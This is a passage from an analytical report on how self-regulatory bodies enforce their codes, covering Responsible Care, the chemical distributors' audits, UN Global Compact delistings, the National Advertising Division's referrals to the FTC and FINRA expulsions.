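The exact figure is less certain than its direction. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found an increase of 7–9% in toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee at members' plants in only a few of their tests. Like King and Lenox, they found no evidence in either version that membership reduced emissions on average.

Membership could increase pollution if it hid a company's performance and so reduced the pressure to improve. Some evidence suggests that regulators went easier on members. Li and Khanna (2018) found in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* that members' facilities had fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones, although they were no less likely to be inspected overall. The study covered safety inspections, so it does not directly explain the emissions, but it suggests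 that an expelled company might lose some relief from regulators.

### Accidents, neighbours and distributors

The programme's early record looks much better on accidents than on emissions. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or about three per 100 plants each year. They counted accidents that caused at least one death or three hospitalisations, according to their slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* A second method, matching members' plants with similar plants of non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants.

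The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affected accidents only by influencing whether companies joined. That is doubtful, because managers under regulatory scrutiny may become more careful about everything. The smaller estimate avoids this assumption but cannot account for unmeasured differences between companies, such as how seriously they already took safety. Both estimates suggest that the programme reduced accidents, and by the smaller one it saved $180 million a year.

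Safety may have improved while emissions did not because companies bear more of the harm from accidents than from emissions. An explosion can destroy a company's equipment and halt production, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Li and colleagues also suggest that following the safety requirements may be in every company's own interest. If so, members needed advice more than discipline, and the programme could advise them without threatening anyone. But the benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Either the programme had achieved most of what it could by then, or other companies had caught up.

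Responsible Care also changed how members dealt with outsiders. Nash describes researchers' 1995 interviews at 16 mid-sized companies. Nearly all had involved more of their employees in community relations, and every one had begun to audit the safety of its chemical carriers. Results inside the plants varied much more. Some companies had only written down what they were already doing, while others had committed significant resources and senior managers' time. The researchers relied largely on the companies' own accounts and had no non-members for comparison. But chemical distributors adopted a code in response, which is some independent evidence of the change in distribution.

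The industry's own figures on safety are even more favourable. 3E, a company that sells compliance services to chemical firms, says the association's members are three times safer than other chemical companies and four times safer than manufacturers in general, but it gives no method for the comparison. Even an accurate comparison of accident rates would not show that Responsible Care made members safer, because they tend to be larger than non-members and may have been safer before they joined. Canadian members' emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999, but the programme's effect is similarly unclear because government reporting rules and legal limits were also pushing emissions down at the time.

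### The effect of mandatory certification

Once certification became mandatory in 2005, researchers could test whether independent audits improved on self-assessment and peer pressure. They usually measure how members' plants changed after 2005 and subtract the change at non-members' plants, which removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) applied this method to 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

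Neither result rules out an effect from certification. Serious accidents are rare enough that a study could miss a modest improvement. Members also knew from 2002 that audits were coming, so the "before" period would include any changes they made before 2005. A large effect on emissions or accidents is still unlikely.

One possible reason is that the auditors certified management practices. A company can have all the required procedures and still emit as much as before, so such an audit may detect missing paperwork without detecting poor performance. Another is that the association may have been no more willing to punish members than before. King and Lenox had argued in 2000 that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", and hoped that third-party verification would make effective penalties possible. The auditors were informed outsiders, but there is no public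 sign that the association expelled anyone because of what they found. If a company that fails its audit has almost no chance of being expelled, better detection adds little to the threat of expulsion.

The two studies cannot separate these explanations. Evidence from an association that both audited its members and removed some would help. Nash called for research on the chemical distributors' code, which combined audits with removals.

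## Removal for refusing an audit or missing a report

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, adopted a code called the Responsible Distribution Process in 1991. It audited its members and, over roughly the next decade, ended at least twelve memberships. According to Nash, all twelve companies had refused a check that the code required.

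The association made its checks more demanding in stages. At first members only had to assess themselves. The board suspended several that missed the first deadline, on 1 July 1992, but all of them later met the requirements and rejoined. From October 1994 members had to send their environmental policies to an outside firm, Underwriters Laboratories, and in 1995 the association terminated the memberships of three companies that refused. In May 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by another outside firm. Nine more companies refused and lost their memberships.

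Companies that admitted the auditors rarely failed. By April 2000, more than 120 audits had been completed, and only three companies had been told they needed a second one. Three times as many had left over the audit. Perhaps most distributors were well run, or the badly run ones had refused to be audited. The audit may also have been easy to pass because, like the audits under Responsible Care, it covered procedures and not results. Nash mentions no company that lost its membership because of what an auditor found.

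### Why distributors wanted audits

The demand for audits came from the distributors themselves, many of whom wanted a single audit that would satisfy all their suppliers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, so manufacturers had secured free access to distributors' sites in their supply contracts. A distributor with ten suppliers could face ten audits, each with its own protocol. The distributors had their own association design the single audit, instead of adopting one from the manufacturers' association, because many of them also bought from companies outside that association.

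Membership therefore had a commercial value that few trade associations can offer. A distributor that lost it could expect to go back to separate audits and might find it harder to keep its suppliers. The companies that refused presumably preferred losing membership to being audited. In that sense they chose to leave, and ending a membership for refusing an audit is much like accepting a resignation.

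Some manufacturers wanted more assurance than the association's audit gave them. Dow, ExxonMobil, Shell Chemical and four others negotiated a second kind of audit for distributors that handled particularly hazardous chemicals. The second audit described how a distributor's workers actually unloaded trucks, for example, while the ordinary one might establish that the distributor had a written procedure for unloading them. A group of 18 manufacturers paid for these audits and could read the results before signing or renewing a contract. The association did not require members to undergo the second audit, because not every distributor dealt with those manufacturers. A distributor could therefore lose customers if the second audit revealed dangerous practices, but it could not lose its membership for refusing that audit.

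### The forest association's expulsions

The American Forest & Paper Association removed more members, and did so faster. In 1996 it made participation in its Sustainable Forestry Initiative a condition of membership. That year it expelled 15 companies, and another 10 resigned, citing the programme as a reason, according to its slide presentation *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999). The association had about 200 members at the end of the decade, so it expelled roughly 7% of its membership in a single year. Removals then became rare, with one suspension in 1997, three in 1998, and one termination in 1999.

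The presentation does not explain the individual expulsions, but their timing suggests that the 15 companies had failed to sign up to the programme or to report under it. The association had no procedure for verifying members' forestry until 1998, so it is unlikely to have expelled 15 companies in 1996 for what they had done in their forests. Even in 1998, verification was optional and a company could carry it out itself. BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) reported that the programme was being criticised for its lack of independent certification.

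The ten companies that resigned in 1996 left for much the same reason that others were expelled, and they made up two-fifths of the companies that left over the programme. Losing them did the association little harm. Its remaining members still represented about 90% of US industrial timberland in 1999, so the companies that left probably owned little forest. Other companies joined in 1997 and cited the programme as a reason.

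Outsiders later made accusations about forestry itself. In December 2006 the Seattle Audubon Society complained that Weyerhaeuser, one of the largest American timber companies, was violating the programme's standards by harming northern spotted owls. The Natural Resources Council of Maine argued that another large company, Plum Creek, should lose its certification for breaking the state's forestry laws. *Groups Challenge Timber Companies Under SFI Rules* (Roberts, 2007) describes both complaints. To decide whether logging has harmed owls, an association needs evidence from the forest and experts to interpret it, and a company such as Weyerhaeuser can afford its own experts.

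### Whether the threat of expulsion changes who joins

The threat of expulsion might also discourage companies from joining if they do not intend to follow the code. Lenox and Nash examined adverse selection in a 2003 comparison of four trade association programmes. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, drew on that study and on earlier work with King to argue that programmes without explicit penalties are likely to attract poor performers. The main evidence is the dirtier membership of Responsible Care. Those companies had little reason to fear expulsion, so the evidence does not show whether a credible threat would have kept them out.

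Lenox's chart of penalties also places four programmes by how closely they monitored members and how severely they punished them. It suggests why the effect of expulsion is hard to isolate by comparing programmes. The textile makers' programme was optional for members of their association and had no outside verification. Responsible Care had voluntary verification and identified laggards to their peers. The forest programme combined voluntary verification with expulsion, and only the distributors' programme combined expulsion with mandatory outside audits. If the distributors attracted better companies than Responsible Care did, either the audits or the expulsions could be the reason.

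Customers can also influence who joins. About a third of the textile association's members took part in its programme, and they tended to supply clothing companies, such as The Gap and Levi's, that had their own codes of conduct. These manufacturers had a reason to join that was unrelated to expulsion. The forest association's record is consistent with enforcement changing a body's membership, since some companies left over the new requirement and others joined because of it. But the association's figures do not show whether the companies that left managed their forests worse than those that stayed.

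### Automatic removal for missed reports

The UN Global Compact has removed far more participants than either association. The United Nations launched it in 2000, so it is not strictly an industry body, but it operates much like a voluntary code with a public list of members. A company joins by sending the Secretary-General a letter from its chief executive endorsing ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and must then report on its progress every year. By mid-2026 the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* page gave a total of 20,671, about as many as the companies now taking part, which number more than 20,000 according to its *Business application handbook*.

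Not all of these were expulsions. The UN Global Compact's *Non-business application handbook* uses "delisted" for every participant that has left, including those that asked to withdraw or ceased to exist after a merger. The Compact can also remove companies for not paying their annual contribution. But missed reports seem to account for most of the total. An earlier version of the Compact's list gave failure to report as the reason for all 16,095 names on it.

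Under its *Integrity Measures Policy* of March 2024, the UN Global Compact lists a company as "non-communicating" on its website if it has not reported by 31 July, and delists it if it still has not reported by the end of December. The rules used to be much more lenient. Berliner and Prakash (2014) noted in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* that a new member could once go four years without reporting before the Compact removed it.

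According to a release on the news service CSRwire, the Compact first used this power in January 2008, when it removed 394 companies, and had removed 630 by June. In the second half of 2014 it removed another 372, about a tenth of those due to report. Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014* reports that 729 companies joined in the same six months, so the Compact was still growing.

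A self-regulatory body is almost certain to notice when a member misses a report, and expelling an inactive member costs little money and causes the body little embarrassment. The companies removed could have stayed by filling in a form, so many of them probably saw almost no value in belonging.

Even so, the Compact has made exceptions when removals threatened its coverage. In 2010, after removing many companies in poorer countries, its board paused delisting for one year for companies from countries outside the OECD and the G20. The official reason was to give participants more help with reporting.

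*Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020) analysed 15,853 companies that joined the Compact between 2000 and 2015 and found that small and medium-sized ones were more likely to leave than large or publicly traded ones. *Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact* reached a similar conclusion about size. This matches the prediction that bodies prefer to expel small members, but it is weak evidence of favouritism because every company faces the same deadline, and small companies have fewer staff to write reports and may get less out of membership.

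A missed report can cost a company much more in the palm oil industry. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, or RSPO, certifies palm oil that meets its standards, and most of its members must report each year once they have belonged for twelve months. It names those that do not, and its penalties increase with each consecutive missed report:

| Missed reports in a row | Penalty | What the member loses |
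|---|---|---|
| One | Warning | Nothing yet |
| Two | Suspension | All membership privileges and the trademark licence at once, and valid certificates after 30 days |
| Three | Termination | Membership, certificates, the trademark licence and the right to trade certified palm oil |

A company removed from the Global Compact loses its listing, its formal ties with the organisation and the use of a logo. A palm oil company that loses its RSPO membership can no longer sell to customers who insist on certified oil. Companies that depend on such customers are therefore unlikely to miss three reports in a row, and the members that do miss them probably have little certified trade to lose.

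### Complaints about serious harm

The Compact has a procedure for substantive breaches, which it calls "systematic or egregious abuse" of its principles. Anyone can submit a complaint, and the Compact's office passes it to the company unless it is frivolous. Under its policy, the Compact can delist a company only as a last resort, and only if the company has admitted the abuse or a court or other competent body has found it guilty. The Compact has no mandate to monitor its participants, so it depends on others to establish the facts.

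The office also reserves a general right to remove a company whose presence damages the Compact's reputation. As of about 2021, it had never used this right, according to *What is the Global Compact?*, a guide by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH). By then the Compact had removed more than 13,000 businesses for failing to report.

In December 2008 two campaign groups asked the Compact to act against PetroChina, alleging that the company's investments in Sudan contributed to grave human rights violations in Darfur. The office declined to treat this as a matter about one company, since the same concerns "could equally apply to a number of companies". The board upheld the decision in July 2009, partly because the matter concerned PetroChina's parent company, which had not joined the Compact. The Forest Stewardship Council's disassociation policy avoids this loophole by covering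 a company's whole corporate group.

A June 2009 complaint against Nestlé included allegations of child labour and slavery in its cocoa supply chain. The Compact's office forwarded it to Nestlé, which replied and kept its status as an active participant because it said it was willing to continue the discussion. The Compact can delist a company that ignores a complaint for long enough, but a company can avoid this by answering letters. The Compact therefore judges whether a company responds, which is much easier than judging whether it did serious harm.

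The mining company Vale came closest to being removed for causing harm. In January 2019, its dam at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed, killing about 245 people and leaving dozens more missing. The following month, campaigners asked the Compact to delist Vale, and the company withdrew under this pressure in May.

The Compact has been firmer in applying rules that require no finding of wrongdoing. It stopped accepting tobacco manufacturers in October 2017 and delisted those already participating on 15 October. Tobacco does substantive harm, but these companies had not broken a promise, and the Compact could identify them by their source of revenue.

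### What reporting rules achieve

Removing participants that don't report makes a membership list more accurate. In November 2016, the number of active non-business participants in the UN Global Compact, such as charities and business associations, fell by more than 2,300, or almost 43%. Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, attributed the fall to missed reports and welcomed it as a sign that the Compact took its own rules seriously, but criticised the Compact for not mentioning the removals in its news section and for pursuing membership growth that included so many inactive members.

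A reporting deadline also gives outsiders something specific to demand. In 2008 a coalition of investors wrote to companies that had failed to report to the Compact, and a third of them then reported. The next year, 50 of 105 reported after receiving a letter. Some might have reported anyway, but the response suggests that many companies will correct a visible, easily fixed failure when an investor points it out.

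The reports are weaker evidence of good conduct because nobody at the Compact verifies them, so a company can report on time while ignoring the principles. The Compact's office has also acknowledged, in another release carried by CSRwire, that a company that fails to report may still be following them.

Berliner and Prakash tested whether Compact members behaved better than non-members, using data on nearly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. They used several statistical methods to account for companies choosing whether to join. Members did worse on the human rights and environmental measures that mattered most and were expensive to improve, and better only on more superficial ones. Berliner and Prakash concluded that members enjoyed the goodwill that came with the UN's name while avoiding costly changes. The Compact was already removing companies for missed reports in the last three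 years of the study period. It has since shortened its deadlines, but a company can still meet them while neglecting the principles.

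## Referral to a government regulator in advertising

The chemical distributors' association and the Global Compact could discipline only companies that had joined them. The National Advertising Division, run by the non-profit BBB National Programs, is not limited to members. Its rules, published as *The Advertising Industry’s Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), define an advertiser as any person or legal entity that advertises nationally, and they allow anyone to complain. The definition of advertising is also broad. In a 2025 case against Maze, a drug developer, the Division evidently counted public filings and investor presentations as advertising, as Mondaq's *Even When NAD Doesn't Decide, It Decides* points out.

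Expulsion is therefore nearly irrelevant. In the terms used earlier, V is zero, so any deterrence has to come from F, the other penalties. A company that ignores the Division can expect a press release and a referral, usually to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Division may also report the advertisement to the platform that carries it, such as Facebook, which can decide whether the advertisement breaks its own policies.

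### One case from complaint to referral

Smile Prep ran a website that ranked companies selling clear aligners, a removable alternative to metal braces. Its only revenue was commission from some of the companies it ranked. SmileDirectClub, which sold aligners, complained to the Division that the rankings favoured the companies that paid.

Smile Prep had to show a reasonable basis for its claims. It did so for its customer reviews, which the Division accepted as the experiences of real customers. But it produced no evidence of the "extensive five-point analysis" supposedly behind its rankings, and too little evidence that one partner's aligners could work in as few as four months. The Division concluded that commissions influenced the rankings, though it found no grounds for calling them "pay to play". In December 2022 it recommended that Smile Prep label its partners' rankings and reviews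 as advertising and change or drop the unsupported claims, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Smile Prep Modify or Discontinue Claims and Disclosures* (2022).

Smile Prep appealed to the National Advertising Review Board, whose five-member panels include advertisers, people from advertising agencies and academics. Advertisers typically have an automatic right to appeal, while challengers need permission, according to Clavio and Carrafiello's *How to stop false advertising without filing a federal lawsuit*. The panel agreed with the Division, as BBB National Programs reported in April 2023 in *National Advertising Review Board Recommends Smile Prep Modify or Discontinue Claims*. Smile Prep promised to make a good-faith effort to change its website, but objected that the decision required more disclosure than the Commission's guidance did.

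SmileDirectClub then complained that the changes were inadequate, and the Board opened a compliance inquiry in which it assessed 54 of them. For example, Smile Prep had added "we feel" to a claim about a partner's customer service and "According to Byte" to claims about that partner's aligners. The Board accepted that the company had acted in good faith but found that most of the modified claims were still inadequate. Smile Prep would not make all the further changes the Board wanted. In September 2023, nine months after the first decision, the Board sent the case to the Commission (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Review Board Refers Smile Prep's Clear Aligners Advertising to FTC*, 2023).

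Two rulings and a compliance inquiry had failed to get Smile Prep to prominently disclose its financial interest. Commission staff then explained to the company why the Board had referred it and what the consequences might be. After that conversation, Smile Prep went back to the Board and added the disclosure, and the Board closed its inquiry, according to Kelley Drye's *Company Complies with NARB Decision on Review Disclosures After FTC Intervenes*.

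Advertisers rarely win on appeal. The case list in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes eight appeals that ended in a ruling. Panels upheld the Division's decision in six, partly upheld it in one and overturned it in one, although the report's summary table counts all eight as upheld. Appeals are also uncommon, at 8% of cases in 2024 and 13% in 2023.

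### How often advertisers refuse

The Division closed 143 matters in 2025. The annual report uses abbreviations without a key, so the descriptions below are inferences from the Division's rules and press releases.

| Outcome | Code | Matters |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported | SUB | 6 |
| Claims changed or dropped | MOD/DISC | 58 |
| Some claims supported, others changed or dropped | S/M/D | 28 |
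| Closed administratively | AC | 19 |
| Compliance check, closed as compliant | COM | 20 |
| Referred to government | RTG | 8 |
| Referred to government after a compliance check | COM/RTG | 4 |

There is strong evidence that RTG means a referral. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025) states that the Division referred nine matters that year, and its table codes eight as RTG and one as COM/RTG. One of the cases coded RTG is that of DKSports, a seller of air-purifier filters, which the Division referred to the Federal Trade Commission for failing to give a substantive response, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer DKSports to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025). Not every referral goes to the Commission. Olshan's *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General* describes a case about a pregnancy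 counselling centre that the Division sent to the Massachusetts attorney general in 2024.

On this reading, the Division referred 12 matters in 2025, or 8% of those it closed. Most of the eight coded RTG were probably refusals to take part. The other four followed compliance checks on advertisers that had already been through a case, but not all of these were open refusals to comply. Simpler Hair Color did not answer the compliance inquiry, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Refers Simpler Hair Color to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025). Smile Prep, which argued its case to the end and then declined to go further, seems to be the less common type.

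A refusal to take part is a procedural breach, and the Division's rules say that it "shall" send the facts to a law enforcement agency if an advertiser elects not to participate. The Division also has less reason than a trade association to spare a large offender, because it loses no dues when it refers a company. It does receive filing fees from large companies that challenge one another's advertisements, but these fees have not prevented referrals. The annual reports list two cases against Charter Communications in 2024 and one against T-Mobile in 2025 as referrals, and both companies use the Division often. In 2025 the Division decided a challenge that Charter had brought against AT&T, whereas an expelled member could not have returned so easily.

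Some advertisers refuse more than once. The Division referred Homintell, which sells air purifiers, in April 2024. The company evidently returned to the process, because by June the Division had issued a second decision under which Homintell was to change its claims. The Division referred it again in February 2025 after a compliance check. Counting an advertiser's return as a success may therefore be premature.

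BBB National Programs says that a "high percentage" of advertisers take part and comply, but its 2025 report gives no rate. A rough estimate from the table is 91%, since advertisers changed or dropped at least some claims, or agreed to, in 86 first-time cases, and another eight ended in referral. Counting the four failed compliance checks as broken promises lowers the rate to 87%.

Even that rate may be too high. In 2024 the Division referred HiSmile, a tooth-whitening company, because it would not confirm that it would follow all the recommendations (BBB National Programs, 2024). Yet the annual report appears to count this as a case in which the claims were changed or dropped. The Division also carried out only 24 compliance checks in 2025, so for most cases the rate measures what advertisers promised.

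Referrals have risen recently but are not unusually high. They averaged 12 a year from 2013 to 2020. They peaked at 15 in 2017 and 16 in 2018, according to conference materials from ANA (2019), an association of advertisers. The average then fell to five a year from 2021 to 2024, which BBB National Programs called "a positive sign". Referrals rose from five in 2023 to nine in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The Division also closed more cases in 2025, and with numbers this small the increase could easily be chance.

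### What the Commission does with a referral

The Commission rarely takes formal action. Mary Engle, then its associate director for advertising practices, broke down the 50 referrals it received from January 2011 to August 2016. Kelley Drye's *FTC Associate Director for Advertising Practices Elucidates the Commission’s Handling of Referrals* reported her percentages, which add up to 98%.

| Result | Share of referrals |
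|---|---|
| Company returned to the Division on the Commission's recommendation | 22% |
| No action, or outcome unclear | 22% |
| Staff resolved the matter without a full investigation | 20% |
| Still under review | 14% |
| Formal investigation, later closed | 8% |
| Connected to an existing Commission investigation or lawsuit | 8% |
| Law enforcement action | 2% |
| No action because of a lawsuit by someone else | 2% |

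Only one referral in 50 had led to law enforcement action. Alexander Goldman, an attorney at the Division, later examined 38 referrals closed between 2015 and 2018, in an article republished by BBB National Programs. The advertiser returned to the Division in 13 cases and changed or dropped its claims in 14. The Commission investigated and closed three, and took no action in eight. Goldman concluded that ignoring the Division was a bad gamble. He had an interest in saying so, but the figures support him if the advertiser's aim is to avoid any contact with the Commission. They exclude cases that were still open, so they would miss any long lawsuits.

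One such lawsuit concerned COORGA Nutraceuticals, which sold a supplement that supposedly eliminated grey hair. The Division referred the company in December 2013, and the Commission sued in May 2015. The case ended in September 2016 with injunctions and an agreement to pay $391,335. A similar case might now produce less money. According to GALA's *Inside NAD 2025*, the Supreme Court has since removed one of the Commission's ways of obtaining financial redress, and Commissioner Mark Meador used the Division's 2025 conference to call on Congress to restore it.

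Some advertisers refuse to cooperate with the Division and face no consequences from the Commission. In February 2020 the Division referred ConsumerTrack to the Commission after the company declined to defend its advertisements for free credit scores. The Commission took no action, citing "resource allocation and enforcement priorities" among its reasons, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's April Closing Letters* reported. In another case, involving Implus, the Commission took a year and a half to decide and then recommended no enforcement, partly because Implus had dropped some of its claims by then. Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD Referral to FTC Ends with Discontinuance of Claims* suggests that the challenger still got some of what it wanted.

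Such a weak threat can work because most advertisers give up little by complying. Suppose dropping a slogan would cost a company $100,000 in profit, and refusing would bring a 50% chance of an inquiry with $300,000 in legal fees. Refusing would cost $150,000 on average, so the company should drop the slogan even if it is sure the Commission will never sue. The same inquiry would hardly influence a company that stood to gain $50 million by refusing. The advertising record is therefore good evidence that referral can settle disputes when little money is at stake, but much weaker evidence that it could make a company abandon a very profitable product or delay its release.

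Advertisers new to the system may also comply after a call from a Commission lawyer, which may be their first sign that the Division's letter was serious. About two-thirds of the referrals in 2017 and 2018 involved advertisers that had never taken part in a case before.

The arrangement depends on the Commission remaining willing to make those calls. At the September 2025 conference, Christopher Mufarrige, who heads its consumer protection bureau, said it would be "business as usual" for referrals, according to BBB National Programs' *NAD 2025*. In the same speech he said the Commission would pursue false claims about AI without promoting uniform standards for the technology in advance. These statements are reassuring for the Division, but they commit the Commission only to receiving cases. The Commission has posted 121 letters resolving referrals, and the newest referral letter on its list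 of recent letters appears to be Smile Prep's. The letters therefore provide little information about what happened to the referrals made in 2024 and 2025.

### Media refusal in Britain and membership in online advertising

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority also judges advertisers that belong to no industry body. It cannot fine them, and its usual penalty is a published ruling. If an advertiser ignores the ruling, the industry committee that writes the advertising code can ask publishers, poster companies and other media owners to refuse its advertisements. Broadcasters must follow the Authority's rulings as a condition of their licences. As a last step, the Authority can refer persistent offenders to Trading Standards, the public service that enforces consumer law. In 2008 it referred the airline Ryanair to the Office of Fair Trading, which then handled such referrals, after repeated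 rulings against its advertisements.

Refusing media space is a more direct penalty than a referral because it can stop a misleading advertisement without waiting for a government lawyer to take up the case. As when some chemical manufacturers dropped unsafe distributors, the penalty comes from businesses the offender needs. But those businesses must turn away revenue, and their refusal cannot remove a claim from the advertiser's own website. The American Division's reports to online platforms are a weaker form of this penalty, because each platform applies its own policy and may leave the advertisement up.

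Members of the Network Advertising Initiative, an American association of companies that use data about people's online activity to target advertisements, promise to follow its privacy code, and its staff review their compliance. The Initiative can suspend or expel a member, or refer it to the Federal Trade Commission. An expelled company would lose the association's endorsement but could go on targeting advertisements, since no law requires it to belong.

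Breaking a promise to follow the code can have more serious consequences for a member than losing its membership. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle the Commission's charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The Commission also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the Initiative's code. It could seek a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case, so a first offender would have been in a better position. Still, joining the code had given the government an additional charge to bring. The Canadian chemical companies' lawyers had feared much the same thing when they advised against signing Responsible Care's principles, and this risk gives companies a reason to prefer vague promises.

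### Harms that no competitor would report

Competitors brought 106 of the 143 matters the Division closed in 2025. They are well placed to detect violations because they can see the advertisements and may lose customers to misleading ones. They also pay filing fees and often supply expensive tests. In the Smile Prep case, a competitor reported both the original claims and the inadequate changes, so the Division needed few investigators of its own.

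Competitors complain about what hurts them, so a system that relies on their complaints can miss claims that harm consumers without taking sales from a rival. If every company in an industry exaggerates in the same way, none has much reason to object. Consumers can file challenges too, but they brought none of the cases closed in 2024 or 2025. Public interest groups brought three of the cases closed in each year. In Britain, by contrast, members of the public submit most complaints.

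The Division responds that it opens about a fifth of its cases itself. In the 2025 table the share is slightly higher, at 34 of 143 matters, or 24%. The Division looks for advertisements that target vulnerable people, exploit consumers' fears or make claims that buyers cannot check, and for gaps in government enforcement. In 2025 it examined debt-settlement companies, health products and influencers who had not clearly disclosed payments. These are sensible priorities. Of the 34 cases, 24 ended with at least some claims changed or dropped, two ended in referral, and none ended with all the claims supported.

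This is a good answer about how cases are chosen but a poor one about how many there are, because thirty-four matters a year can cover only a tiny part of American advertising. A company whose rivals have no reason to complain still runs little risk. The Division can partly compensate by choosing cases that set an example for a whole industry, as it did when it reviewed claims about AI products from Apple, Microsoft and Samsung. In Apple's case, it decided that the company had to disclose that some advertised features were not yet available.

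The Division is also limited to judging whether advertising is truthful or misleading, and more monitoring would not change that. If a company accurately described a dangerous product, the Division would have no basis for a case, no matter who complained.

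## Expulsion backed by law in the securities industry

A brokerage that FINRA expels has to stop trading for the public, because the Securities Exchange Act generally requires it to belong to FINRA as well as register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). V, as defined earlier, is therefore roughly the value of the whole business. An advertiser that defies the National Advertising Division, by contrast, can keep selling while the Federal Trade Commission decides whether to act.

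FINRA also monitors its members far more closely than a typical trade association does. Its staff conducted 970 routine examinations of member firms in 2025, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), enough to cover about three firms in ten. They also worked on more than 6,500 inquiries into specific concerns, and FINRA's systems processed an average of 885 billion market events a day. Members' fees pay for most of this. Representatives of member firms share the board with people from outside the industry, but FINRA must file new rules and fees with the SEC, which also inspects its work.

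### From examination to expulsion

A case may begin with an examination, a complaint or a suspicious pattern in trading data. FINRA's staff can demand documents and testimony from any member. If they find a violation serious enough for formal discipline, the firm can settle by accepting a penalty without admitting or denying the findings. A firm that refuses to settle goes before a hearing panel, normally made up of a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. It can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals.

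AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* recounts how Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, fought its case through several of these stages. In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine of charging unreasonable fees, trading without authorisation and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a hearing panel found that the firm had misused customers' funds, among other violations, and imposed a permanent bar. The panel also ordered Alpine to pay customers more than $2.3 million and to stop the offending practices. Alpine appealed and stayed in business. By April 2023 FINRA had concluded that Alpine had committed more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop, charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, and it opened a faster proceeding to expel the firm.

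Alpine had already sued, arguing that FINRA's powers were unconstitutional. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from carrying out an expedited expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the court thought Alpine was likely to show that a private body may not bar a firm from the industry without prior government review. FINRA filed a rule change on 2 June 2025, the day the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*.

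Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions* reported that in the original proceeding, FINRA's appeal council also decided to expel Alpine but cut the payment to customers to $802,678. That decision came more than five years after the complaint. A district judge has since dismissed Alpine's constitutional suit. FINRA won most of the legal arguments, but the delay hurt customers, because FINRA found that Alpine had kept overcharging them during the appeal. K, the cost of a legal fight, can evidently be high even for a body with legal backing, because a firm that stands to lose its whole business has strong reason to contest the decision, and courts have good reason to insist on a review.

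Settlements avoid this delay, but the expulsion may still come too late to affect the firm. In June 2026 FINRA expelled Reid & Rudiger, a New York brokerage, for trading excessively in 20 customers' accounts over six years, in some cases with intent to defraud or reckless disregard for the customer. The customers paid about $2 million in commissions and trading costs and lost about $2.7 million. One account would have had to earn more than 111% a year to break even.

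The firm had only nine brokers and was closing when FINRA expelled it. Kelly (2026) reported in *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* that the firm had asked to withdraw from the industry at the end of April, and that FINRA had cancelled its registration in early June because it had not paid its fees. The expulsion therefore had little effect on the firm. Its two founders received a more serious penalty, as FINRA barred them from working with any member firm.

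FINRA can still bring a case against a brokerage for two years after it resigns. It also has power over some people who never joined. In June 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a firm owner's argument that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered, though InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) noted that the court also raised questions about whether such cases should go before a jury.

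### How often FINRA expels firms

The table below combines membership figures from FINRA (2026), an annual snapshot of the industry, with disciplinary figures from FINRA's *Key Statistics* and, for 2025, its annual report.

| Year | Member firms at year-end | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | Individuals barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,435 | 2 | 2 | 246 |
| 2021 | 3,394 | 1 | 3 | 269 |
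| 2022 | 3,378 | 7 | 3 | 227 |
| 2023 | 3,298 | 5 | 4 | 178 |
| 2024 | 3,249 | 4 | 4 | 182 |
| 2025 | 3,184 | 1 | 4 | 187 |

From 2020 to 2024, FINRA expelled 19 firms, or about one in 880 each year. Including 2025, the total is 20 and the annual rate is almost exactly one in 1,000. At that rate, an association with 190 members, about the size of the American Chemistry Council in 2000, would expel a member about once every five years. Responsible Care's first decade without an expulsion is therefore less unusual than it looks, even though FINRA has far stronger powers.

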